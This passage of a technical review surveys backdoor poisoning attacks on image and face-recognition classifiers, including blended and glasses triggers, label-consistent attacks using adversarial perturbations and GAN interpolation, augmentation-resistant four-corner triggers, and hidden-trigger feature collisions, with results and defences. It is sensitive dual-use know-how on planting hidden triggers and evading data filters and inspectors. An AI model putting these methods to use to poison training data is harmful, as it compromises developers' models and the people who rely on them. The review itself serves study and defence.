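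The proof doesn't quite cover Chen's insider. Its attacker doesn't need any individual training examples, but does need to know the architecture, the learning algorithm, the size of the training set, limits on the inputs and outputs, and $L$. The proof also sets no upper limit on $\alpha$. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Peinemann and colleagues, the pattern added at test time had about four times the vector length of the largest clean image, and a camera may be unable to produce such an input. Blending two valid images always gives a valid image, but the strength of the blend can't go above 1.

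In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) use weakened triggers in training to get past defences that examine feature representations. They credit the idea to Chen's paper, where the aim was to avoid detection by people.

### Glasses as the key

Nobody can blend noise into their own face in front of a camera. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried accessories, which cover only some of the pixels:

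$$x'_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \alpha \, k_{i,j} + (1 - \alpha)\, x_{i,j} & \text{where the accessory covers the face} \\ x_{i,j} & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the accessory is opaque, as if the person were wearing it. The experiments used pictures of purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses from the internet, pasted onto faces in several sizes. With opaque glasses of medium size, 57 poisoned samples gave a success rate of around 90% for both pairs.

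To hide the glasses from an inspector, they then made them faint in training ($\alpha = 0.2$) and opaque at test time. Medium purple sunglasses still passed 90% with 57 samples. The black frames mostly failed with so few samples. The large pair reached 7.25% with 57, and the medium pair 22.13% with 115. The frames needed about ten times as many samples as the sunglasses to do equally well, although every pair passed 90% by 577. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they change a larger area around the eyes.

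The wrong-key test came out well for the attacker. Other glasses never produced the target label, even without the 0.85 threshold.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) repeated the sunglasses attack on the same dataset and the same kind of network. With sunglasses added to the faces of 180 randomly chosen people, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and clean accuracy was 97.8%. This check came from a different group than the original attack, two of whom had co-written *BadNets*. The paper gives the number of people but not the number of poisoned images, so it supports the claim that the attack works without confirming how few samples it needs.

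### What share of the data was poisoned

The dataset has many more pictures of some people than of others. To even this out, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images of each of the 1,283 people in every epoch, or round of training, for a total of 115,470 images per epoch. Their sample counts of 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154 seem to be 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of this total, rounded down. In the text they compare the same counts with the full 600,000 images, which makes the percentages about five times smaller.

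| Poisoned samples | Share of about 600,000 images | Share of 115,470 | Share of the target person's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0008% | 0.004% | 1% |
| 57 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 11% |
| 115 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 20% |

The last column assumes a target with the average number of clean images, about 470. This column may matter most for how the attack works, because the poisoned samples all carry the target's name and share the 90 places with the target's real pictures. If every image is equally likely to be drawn, 57 poisoned samples take about 10 of the 90 places in each epoch. For a person with only 100 clean images, close to the minimum in this dataset, they take about 33. Since the attacker chooses the target, a set of poisoned samples that is tiny relative to the whole dataset can make up about a third of the images the network trains on under that person's name.

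### Real glasses on real people

Chen and colleagues ran a somewhat larger physical test than *BadNets*, which used a single stop sign. They photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses, which gave 50 photographs.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate network for each wearer and each pair of glasses. They poisoned the training data with the 20 photographs of the other four friends in those glasses, plus up to 180 dataset faces with a picture of the glasses faintly blended in, so the network was never trained on photographs of the test wearer. They found that the attack needed both real and edited photographs, which means the insider has to persuade a few people to pose in the glasses.

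Success varied widely between wearers. With the sunglasses, two wearers reached 100% after 40 poisoned samples, while the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, as they had in the digital tests. Every wearer reached at least 20% with them after 80 samples, but each wearer had only five test photographs, so 20% is a single photograph. Chen and colleagues point out, fairly, that an intruder can turn their head and needs only one angle to work.

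All 50 photographs show someone in glasses, and the experiment has no pictures of the same friends without them for comparison. The poisoned and test photographs probably shared a camera and a setting as well as the glasses, so it is hard to know how much of the attack's success was due to the glasses.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, called these results "mixed" and collected 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects. When a quarter of the training data was poisoned, six of the objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and stickers, succeeded at least 98% of the time on one standard network. Clip-on earrings, which Chen and colleagues had suggested as a possible key, succeeded 69% of the time. The earrings did worse because of their position rather than their size. Temporary tattoos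 about as small worked, while sunglasses fell from 99% to 81% when Wenger and colleagues moved them off the face in the images, because the network makes little use of anything outside the face. They also found that real glasses worked even when the training data contained only pasted-on glasses rather than posed photographs.

That is much stronger evidence that worn objects can act as triggers. But Chen's test, though small, is a harder test of whether they work on new wearers. Wenger and colleagues split each trigger's photographs at random between training and testing, so the same ten people wore the object in both.

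A defender may be able to identify which accessory triggers a backdoor by studying the network. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) included the correct accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, in their top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

### Three defences that Chen and colleagues tried

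The simplest defence is to count the pictures under each name and look for an excess, since all the poisoned samples carry the target's name. The clean dataset was already so uneven, though, that 57 extra pictures of one person didn't stand out. Counting could still help a developer who knows how many pictures each person should have, unless the attacker replaces pictures instead of adding them. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes such an attack on software that tells live faces from fakes. The attacker replaces original images with altered ones in the same class, so the counts don't change.

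The next defence looked for outliers. Chen and colleagues averaged all the training images into one mean image, measured each image's pixel-by-pixel distance from it, and removed the farthest 5%. None of the roughly 30,000 images removed was poisoned. They ran this test on the single-photograph attack and on the faint glasses, which are about the hardest cases for it. A face with slight noise is about as far from the mean as the same face without it, and faint glasses cover a small part of the image and move those pixels only a fifth of the way towards the glasses' colour. Distance from the mean depends far more on things like lighting and background. The method also ignores the labels, which are the only thing wrong with the poisoned images in the single-photograph attack.

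Goldblum and colleagues conclude that looking for outliers among raw inputs works only for simple data with few dimensions. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) moved the search to the feature representations of a trained network, where poisoned images separate from clean ones because training strengthens any signal that predicts the label well. Blending is harder to detect with this approach too. Of six older attacks that Qi and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, the blended attack produced the poisoned images that separated least from clean ones.

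The last defence was to start from a clean model. VGG-Face is a 38-layer network that its makers had trained on 2.6 million pictures of celebrities. Chen and colleagues kept its first 37 layers fixed and trained only the last one on the poisoned data. (The Swedish test in *BadNets* was the reverse, with poisoned early layers and clean retraining.)

| Attack | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, last layer only |
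|---|---|---|
| Single photograph | 100% with 5 samples | 100% with 5 |
| Hello Kitty, 0.05 in training, 0.2 at test | 95.70% with 230 | 92.70% with 1,154 |
| Random pattern, 0.2 in training, 0.5 at test | 97.43% with 115 | 99.86% with 11 |
| Medium purple sunglasses, opaque | about 90% with 57 | 93.13% with 230 |
| Medium purple sunglasses, faint in training | above 90% with 57 | 95.12% with 1,154 |

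The clean layers made the cartoon and the sunglasses harder to plant and the random pattern much easier. This is probably because fixed layers can't learn to detect the trigger, so the last layer can use only the activations the trigger already causes. A good face network gives nearly the same representation for a person with and without glasses, so faint sunglasses would have little effect. A face half covered in noise is unlike anything in the celebrity pictures, so its representation may be easy to distinguish.

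Overall, real glasses were no harder to use as a trigger on VGG-Face than on DeepID. One friend's reading glasses reached 100% on VGG-Face with 20 poisoned samples, while 200 hadn't been enough on DeepID. But the models differ in image size as well as pretraining. DeepID works on images of 47 × 55 pixels and VGG-Face on 224 × 224, so a thin red frame that almost disappears in the smaller images may be easy to see in the larger ones.

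## Label-consistent attacks: keeping every label correct

Chen and colleagues could make a pair of glasses almost invisible in the training images, but each image was still labelled with the wrong person's name. In a label-consistent attack, as Tsipras and colleagues use the term, every poisoned sample looks correctly labelled to a person, so the labels no longer reveal the poisoning. Many papers call such attacks "clean-label".

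The idea also applies to text. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) give the example of a hateful tweet that an attacker has labelled as free of hate speech. A person checking the data might well suspect that label, but would have no reason to question the label "harmless" on a harmless tweet with the trigger added.

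### Finding mislabelled images with a small trusted set

Few developers will check 50,000 images by hand, so Tsipras and colleagues tested whether a simple program could pick out the ones worth checking. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to rank all 50,000 images in a CIFAR-10 training set by loss, highest first. They had poisoned 100 of these images using the *BadNets* method. A frog labelled "bird" should rank near the top because the classifier gives that label a low probability.

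The 300 images with the highest loss included more than 20 of the poisoned ones. A random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 on average, so the ranking found poisoned images at over 30 times the random rate, even though the classifier was trained on only about 2% as much data as the full training set holds. Nearly 80 poisoned images remained undiscovered, and 75 can be enough to plant a backdoor, so deleting only the discovered images might not have stopped the attack. But a developer who saw 20 images with the same pattern in the corner and plainly wrong labels would know that someone had tampered with the data.

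An attacker could design poisoned samples to get past this particular filter. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry chose not to in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the same paper, because nobody can be sure of evading every filter. They accepted that a program might flag their images and focused on fooling the person who would then inspect them. Standard datasets contain many poor images, so a blurry bird labelled "bird" is unlikely to look suspicious.

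They ran the same filter on their own attacks, each with 300 poisoned images. One poisoned image was among the 20 training images with the highest loss, but its label looked right. They also checked the 20 poisoned images with the highest loss from each attack. Some were badly distorted, but none was clearly mislabelled.

### Why stamping correctly labelled images often fails

The simplest label-consistent attack is to add the trigger only to images that really show the target class, such as birds, and keep their correct label. Tsipras and colleagues tried this with each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the target. The attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images. With 1,250, a quarter of the target class, its success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

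The problem for the attacker is that a network can recognise a bird without the trigger. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, shows why this matters. The network computes a raw score, or logit, $z_j$ for each class $j$ and turns the scores into probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class $c$, then

$$p = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c} = -(1 - p)$$

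The last expression is the gradient on the correct logit, and its size, $1 - p$, sets how hard a training image pushes that logit up. Suppose the network already gives a clear photograph of a bird a probability of 0.98. The push is then 0.02. For a bird that gets a probability of only 0.10, the push is 0.90, or 45 times as strong. (These probabilities are made up for illustration.)

If some neuron in the network detects the trigger, the same factor controls how fast its connection to "bird" grows. For a last layer that adds up weighted activations, the gradient on the weight $w$ from that neuron is

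$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -(1 - p)\, a$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation. Once the network can recognise birds, a stamped photograph of an ordinary bird barely changes $w$. Early in training, before the network recognises anything, the push is larger, which would explain why it still forms a weak association between the trigger and the label.

The same simple attack had better results in later tests. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues stamped a 4 × 4 patch on correctly labelled images in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), and the same group did so again in a longer study, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021). *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used the *BadNets* trigger on CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic signs.

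| Test | Images | Network | Share of target class poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgnia and colleagues (2020) | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 10% | 57% |
| Borgnia and colleagues (2021) | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 10% | 45.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5%, 10%, 20% | 31%, 45%, 78% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 5%, 10%, 20% | 63%, 78%, 80% |
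| Nguyen and colleagues | Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 5%, 10%, 20% | 6%, 6%, 6% |

Plain stamping can therefore work, at least on some networks and with enough images. The patches, training procedures and classes tested all differed, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most. The traffic-sign attack may have failed completely, because Nguyen and colleagues' definition of success does not exclude test images that really belong to the target class. Still, the best of these attacks needed hundreds of images, while about 75 mislabelled images had been enough.

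### Moving an image towards another class

If the network ignores the trigger because the bird is easy to recognise, the attacker can make the bird harder for the network to recognise, as long as a person still sees a bird. Tsipras and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, both times adding the trigger afterwards and keeping the original label.

Their first method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator that produces images and a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images more realistic. The generator $G$ starts from a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and similar vectors give similar images. Moving gradually from the vector for a frog to the vector for a horse produces images that change smoothly from one animal into the other. Averaging the pixels of the two photographs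 would produce an image that looks like a double exposure.

A photograph doesn't come with a latent vector, so the attacker has to search for one. For an image $x_1$ from the target class and an image $x_2$ from another class, gradient descent looks for the vectors whose generated images are closest to the originals:

$$z_i = \arg\min_{z} \; \|x_i - G(z)\|_2$$

The attacker then generates an image from a point between the two vectors:

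$$x = G\big((1 - \tau)\, z_1 + \tau z_2\big)$$

With $\tau = 0$ this gives the generator's copy of the original image, and with $\tau = 1$ its copy of the other one. (The paper prints $\tau$ and $1 - \tau$ the other way round, but its figures follow the order used here.)

Even the copies at $\tau = 0$ differed noticeably from the originals. To improve them, Tsipras and colleagues trained each GAN on only the two classes it had to interpolate between. The images usually stayed plausible up to $\tau = 0.2$. With deer as the target class and 300 poisoned images, smaller values worked about as badly as plain stamping, and the attack improved substantially from 0.2 upwards. They chose 0.2. The attacker has little room to change this value, because lower values leave the images too easy to classify and higher ones can make them stop looking like deer.

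### Changing the pixels to raise the loss

The second method uses adversarial perturbations. These normally make a finished model misclassify a test image, but here the attacker uses them to make training images difficult for a model that doesn't exist yet. The attacker takes an existing classifier with parameters $\theta$ as a surrogate and looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit:

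$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x' - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon}{\arg\max} \; \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta)$$

Here $y$ is the image's true label, which is also the target label. The attacker uses projected gradient descent to search for the perturbation, and computes it once, before the victim starts training. This works because perturbations computed on one network often cause errors in others.

The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the size of the change, and is unrelated to the probability $p$ above. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values between 0 and 255. If spread evenly, an $\ell_2$ limit of 300 would therefore allow a change of $300 / \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.4$ in each value, though the perturbation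 can change some values much more and others hardly at all.

Tsipras and colleagues computed the perturbations on adversarially trained surrogates, which are networks trained to withstand such changes. Large perturbations computed on these networks tend to make an image look like another class to people too. At the size limit they finally chose, perturbations computed on an ordinary network worked about as well, but at twice that limit the results differed greatly.

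"Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks" tested adversarial perturbations with $\ell_2$ limits of 300, 600 and 1,200 and $\ell_\infty$ limits of 8, 16 and 32. At the smallest limit in each norm, the images looked much like the originals, even side by side. At the middle limits a few seemed to have changed class, and at the largest many did. Larger limits also made the attack stronger. With airplanes as the target class and 75 poisoned images, the middle and largest limits gave success rates above 70%, compared with almost zero for stamping the trigger on unaltered images.

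Those results come partly from images that don't match their labels, which the attack is supposed to avoid. An airplane that looks like a bird but is labelled "airplane" would look mislabelled to an inspector. Tsipras and colleagues therefore used an $\ell_2$ limit of 300 for their main tests, and every image they inspected at that limit matched its label. They made this judgement without independent inspectors.

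### Results on CIFAR-10

The main tests used an ordinary residual network, a fully visible 3 × 3 trigger in one corner, and no cropping or flipping of the training images. With 75 perturbed images, or 1.5% of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the ten classes. The perturbation attack beat plain stamping by a wide margin for almost every class, except with 20 poisoned images, the smallest number tested.

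The GAN attack also beat plain stamping for most classes, most clearly at 75 and 300 images, but usually did worse than perturbations. Neither attack was as effective as *BadNets* with the same number of images, so an attacker who wants correct labels has to poison more samples or accept a lower success rate.

Clean accuracy stayed at 87%, or 92% when training included cropping and flipping, except when the attack poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. With the trigger on every training bird, the network relied entirely on the trigger to recognise birds and misclassified those without it. Clean accuracy fell by up to 10 points, as it would if the network got one of the ten classes entirely wrong, and a developer would notice the drop immediately.

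*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested the perturbation attack independently. With 500 poisoned images and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16, the attack succeeded in 86% of 100 trials on a network like the original one and in 80% on ResNet-18, a more common design. When the limit was lowered to 8, the success rate fell to 10%. As the paper describes the attack, the limit applies to the finished image, including the trigger, so lowering it may have made the trigger fainter as well as making the bird easier to recognise.

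They also objected that attacks advertised as clean-label, including this one, often leave easily visible distortions. Their printed examples come from two other methods, which weakens the objection to this attack. It still suggests checking how much each label-consistent attack changes the image before comparing them.

### Making the trigger fainter

A black-and-white square in the corner of an image can reveal the attack even when the label is correct. Tsipras and colleagues therefore changed the existing values of the corner pixels by a fixed amount, called the amplitude, instead of replacing the pixels. They added the amplitude to each colour value where the pattern is white and subtracted it where the pattern is black. With an amplitude of 16, a value of 120 becomes 136 or 104, which is hard to see in a photograph. An amplitude of 255 reproduces the original black-and-white pattern.

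They tested trigger amplitudes of 16, 32 and 64 with dogs as the target class. None of them worked with 75 poisoned images, but all did with 300 or more. At 300 images, the attack's success rose steadily with each doubling of the amplitude from 16 to 64, and a trigger at 64 worked about as well as the fully visible one at 255.

As in the blended attack by Chen and colleagues, a model trained on a faint trigger also responded to a stronger one at test time. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the fully visible version succeeded nearly 100% of the time. A developer who tests a suspicious model with the trigger as it appears in the training data could therefore seriously underestimate how effective the backdoor is.

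The choice of pattern matters too. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the trigger with one from another attack, shrunk to the same 3 × 3 size, success fell from 86% to 2%. It rose to 97% with a 5 × 5 patch and 100% with an 8 × 8 patch. They do not explain why the substitute pattern did so badly, but the result shows that the success rate of one small patch does not represent the whole method.

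### What cropping and flipping do to a trigger

Most developers use data augmentation, which randomly alters the images each time the network trains on them, so that it learns to recognise a bird in any position. The standard procedure for CIFAR-10 flips some images left to right and crops them by a couple of pixels. The attacker adds the trigger before this step, so augmentation alters the trigger too. A flip reverses it and moves it to the opposite corner, and a two-pixel crop can remove most of a pattern three pixels wide.

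Turner and colleagues found success rates close to zero across nearly all classes and poisoning rates when they combined a faint one-corner trigger with augmentation. Schwarzschild and colleagues had a similar result in their test with 500 poisoned images, where adding augmentation and a standard rescaling of pixel values reduced the success rate from 86% to 1%.

Tsipras and colleagues got around this by putting the pattern in all four corners, each copy flipped to match its position. A left-to-right flip then leaves the trigger unchanged, and at least one copy survives any crop. With frogs as the target class, this version succeeded despite augmentation more than 80% of the time with 300 or more poisoned images. Without augmentation, the one-corner and four-corner triggers did about equally well, so the extra pixels probably don't explain the improvement. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured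 the 1% with a trigger in one corner, so that result doesn't show how the improved attack would have done in their tests.

Augmentation even made the four-corner attack stronger. Tsipras and colleagues guess that cropped and flipped images are harder to learn, so the network relies more on whatever stays the same, which now includes the trigger. They did not test this guess separately, but it fits the rest of their explanation.

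With perturbed images, a faint four-corner trigger and data augmentation combined, the attack worked for most classes with at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. The poisoned images looked much like the originals. This is the version a developer should worry about, and it needs about four times as many poisoned images as the basic test, which used 75.

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* suggests using the same sensitivity at test time, by flipping or shrinking each image before the model classifies it. A flip would move a one-corner trigger away from where the network learned it. Flipping should not affect the symmetrical four-corner version, but shrinking might.

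Stronger kinds of augmentation combine two training images. One of them, mixup, averages the images and their labels in the same proportions:

$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1 - \lambda)\, x_2, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1 - \lambda)\, y_2$$

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels according to area. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues tested both against plain patches and against the attack by Tsipras and colleagues, averaging each result over 20 runs.

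| Poisoned images | Success without mixing | With mixup | With CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch on 10% of the target class | 45.6% | 23.9% | 7.0% |
| Plain patch on the whole target class | 98.3% | 99.8% | 14.1% |
| Perturbed images with a trigger | 65% | 25% | 15% |

Mixup makes the patch fainter but leaves it whole. If every bird image has the patch, every mixture that is part bird contains the patch in the same proportion, so the patch still predicts the label perfectly. CutMix can cut the patch in two or paste over it. It also produces mixtures that contain part of a bird and no patch, so the network has to learn what birds look like. In the test with the whole class poisoned, CutMix raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 94.2%. It might work less well against a trigger in all four corners, since one rectangle will rarely cover every copy.

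### Evidence that hard images strengthen the backdoor

To test their explanation for why attacks with perturbed images succeed more often than those with plain ones, Tsipras and colleagues tracked the loss on 300 poisoned automobile images during training, with and without the trigger. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as for clean images, and often lower, but without it the loss stayed high until the end of training. The other classes showed the same pattern.

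A network of this size can usually memorise difficult training images, but here it evidently didn't need to, because the trigger was enough to get the label right. That supports the explanation fairly directly, although the evidence comes from networks in which the attack had been set up to succeed. The comparison between perturbation sizes is stronger evidence, because the success rate rose when the attacker made the images harder to classify.

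Making the images hard to recognise isn't enough, however. Tsipras and colleagues also added random noise to images of dogs before stamping the trigger on them. A little noise helped the attack, but a lot of noise ruined it, even though it made the dogs extremely hard to recognise. They suggest that the trigger has to override other features in an image, not just supply an answer when there are none. At test time it will be on a clear photograph of a horse, and it has to outweigh everything that indicates a horse.

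A small calculation makes this concrete. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed amount $t$ to the logit for "bird". The odds of "bird", $p / (1 - p)$, are then multiplied by $e^t$. An image of pure noise might leave the network with a one-in-ten guess, or $p = 0.10$. To raise that to 0.98, training has to find

$$t = \log\left(\frac{0.98}{0.02}\right) - \log\left(\frac{0.10}{0.90}\right) \approx 6.1$$

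The network might instead classify a bird with an adversarial perturbation as a horse, giving "bird" a probability of only 0.001. Reaching 0.98 from there takes $t \approx 10.8$. If each trigger is then added to a real horse that also starts at 0.001, the one learned from noise raises "bird" to about 0.31, so the network still classifies the image as a horse, while the one learned from perturbed birds raises it to 0.98. Real networks don't add a fixed amount for a trigger, but the example shows why training on an image with misleading content produces a stronger backdoor than training on an image with none.

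The same reasoning may explain why GAN images did less well than perturbed ones. GAN images tend to be blurry, with the features of both classes smoothed out, so they are closer to the noise case. Turner and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They ran the noise experiment to investigate it, and the outcome was consistent with it.

*Wicked Oddities* provides a separate test, because its attacker doesn't distort the images apart from adding the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues looked for images in the target class that were already unusual. They passed each image through a public pretrained network and measured the distance from its features to those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the same class. Stamping the *BadNets* trigger on the most isolated 5% of the class gave a success rate of 90% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, compared with 31% for a random 5%. Both attacks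 used the same kind of images, labels and trigger, so this is good evidence that difficulty itself matters.

On traffic signs, though, choosing unusual images in this way raised success only from about 6% to 7%, and choosing them with another pretrained network raised it to 10%. Choosing such images evidently can't make the attack work when the victim model barely learns the trigger.

Nguyen and colleagues also use the idea to explain why mislabelled attacks are so effective, since a frog labelled "bird" is about the hardest example of that class an attacker could supply. On this view, the perturbations of Tsipras and colleagues recover some of the advantage of a wrong label without mislabelling the image.

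*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) counts how often a network learns a poisoned sample and later gets it wrong, which it calls a forgetting event. Removing up to 40% of the poisoned samples, choosing only ones the network had never forgotten, barely lowered the attack's success rate. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the same explanation of why hard samples help, and describes later attacks that choose them by loss, gradient size or forgetting events.

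### What the attacker needs to know

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure and has similar data. Tsipras and colleagues also tested two attackers who know less. Both used CINIC-10, a dataset that has the same ten classes and image size as CIFAR-10 and includes shrunken ImageNet photographs.

One of these attackers has no GAN and simply averages pixels, mixing an image $x$ from the target class with a randomly chosen image $z$ from CINIC-10:

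$$x' = (1 - \tau)\, x + \tau z$$

This was generally weaker than moving through a GAN's latent space, as the double-exposure effect would suggest, but it still beat plain stamping.

The other attacker computes perturbations on a network with a different architecture from the victim's. Tsipras and colleagues trained a VGG-style surrogate on 50,000 CINIC-10 images and used it to attack their residual network, a pairing they chose because perturbations transfer less well between these two designs than between most others. The attack lost some strength but still did much better than plain stamping. An attacker evidently doesn't need an exact copy of the victim's model, although this one still knew the victim's ten classes and had tens of thousands of labelled images of them.

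An attacker who contributes data but can't choose the labels can also use a label-consistent attack, because anyone who labels a perturbed image of a bird should still call it a "bird". *Wicked Oddities* describes an attacker with even less access, who supplies images for only one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's model.

With a better trigger, an attacker may not even need the surrogate. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a fixed pattern calculated from a formula, without training a model or looking at the victim's data. With changes of at most 10 on the 255-point scale, it reached success rates of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 from 20 correctly labelled images, 0.04% of the training set. The attack by Tsipras and colleagues had gained little from 20 images. An attacker can therefore get a network to learn the trigger either by making the image harder to classify or by designing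 a trigger that is easier to learn.

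## Later correct-label attacks: hidden triggers and smaller budgets

Tsipras and colleagues kept every label correct but still put the trigger on the poisoned images, so a developer who noticed the same pattern on many pictures of birds could discover both the attack and its trigger. Some later attacks keep the trigger out of the training data. Others leave it in but make it so easy to learn that a few faint copies are enough. The hidden-trigger attacks grew out of an earlier attack that targeted single photographs and used no trigger.

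### Feature collision

The last layer of a network takes only an image's feature representation as input, and two images that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same representation. In a feature collision, the attacker alters an image of one class until its representation is close to that of an image from another class, while a person still sees the original class.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to make a network misclassify one chosen test image. Suppose the attacker wants it to classify a particular photograph $t$ of a fish as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary picture $b$ of a dog and looks for

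$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta \|x - b\|_2^2$$

where $f$ gives the representation just before the last layer. The first term pulls the representation towards that of the fish. The second keeps the pixels close to the dog, so that a person would still label the image "dog", and $\beta$ sets the balance.

This works best when the victim retrains only the last layer. With two classes, that layer comes down to a weight vector $w$, and the gap between its scores for the two images has a limit:

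$$|w \cdot f(p) - w \cdot f(t)| \leq \|w\| \, \|f(p) - f(t)\|$$

Training moves the poisoned image's score well onto the "dog" side. If the fish's representation is nearly the same as the poisoned image's, the fish's score must move there too, unless the weights become very large.

Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times on a network that separated dogs from fish, each time with a different test image and a single poisoned image. Every attempt succeeded, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. But the conditions favoured the attack. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit all of them exactly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues point this out and don't expect 100% success in general.

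Retraining the whole network undid the attack. In a test on CIFAR-10, the poisoned image was a frog that had the same representation as an airplane. Training changed the network's early layers until the frog's representation was back among those of other frogs, while the airplane's stayed among those of other airplanes. A collision exploits a flaw in the network's features, and training on a correctly labelled poisoned image corrects that flaw.

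To get round this, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisoned images and blended the test image into each at 30% opacity. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time at getting a bird classified as a dog. The blending resembles that of Chen and colleagues' cartoon pattern, except that here the attacker never alters the test image.

The attacker also has to know the victim's feature extractor. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes collisions as reliable against a known model but harder to achieve across different extractors. Collisions can also make the poisoned image detectable, because a frog whose representation lies among airplanes has a different label from its neighbours. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) uses that mismatch as the basis for a defence.

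### Hiding the trigger until test time

A single misclassified fish is not a backdoor. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned feature collision into one by changing what the poisoned image collides with. They chose a source class, whose images the attacker wants the network to misclassify, and a target class. In one of their pairs, the source was coffeepots and the target was Scottish deerhounds. The attacker pastes a trigger patch on a photograph of a coffeepot to get $\tilde{s}$, and then alters a photograph $t$ of a deerhound:

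$$\arg\min_z \; \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 16$, no pixel value changes by more than 16 on the 255-point scale. The result $z$ still looks like a deerhound, but its representation is close to that of a coffeepot with the patch. The attacker adds $z$ to the training data and keeps $\tilde{s}$ private, so no training image contains the patch.

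A single poisoned image would match only one coffeepot with the patch in one place. Saha and colleagues therefore optimised many poisoned images together, so that the attack would cover coffeepots the attacker had never seen. At every step they sampled new coffeepot images, pasted the patch at random positions, and paired each poisoned image with a patched one whose representation was nearby.

In the main test, the victim had 800 clean training images of each of two classes, and the attacker added 100 poisoned images to the target class. These made up about 11% of that class and 6% of the whole training set. The victim retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image network already trained on ImageNet, to separate the two classes. Averaged over ten pairs of classes, poisoning lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.3% to 98.2%, and on source images with the trigger from 98.7% to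 43.7%. Since there were only two classes, the model assigned the other 56.3% of the triggered images to the target class.

Saha and colleagues also ran the *BadNets* attack in the same setting, with a visible patch and wrong labels. The table shows their accuracy figures converted to attack success rates on the source class.

| Poisoned images | *BadNets* | Hidden Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
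| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

Hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack, which makes sense when the earlier layers are frozen. *BadNets* trains the last layer on the representation of a patched coffeepot labelled "deerhound", and the hidden-trigger attack trains it on nearly the same vector with the same label. The last layer never receives the pixels, so the two attacks have nearly the same effect on it.

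The attack also worked in tasks with more than two classes. In a 20-class task, 400 poisoned images gave a success rate of 69.3% when the patch had to work on a single source class. The rate was 30.7% when it had to work on every class except the target, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a classifier with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the success rate for a single source class was 36% with 400 poisoned images and 63.4% with 1,000.

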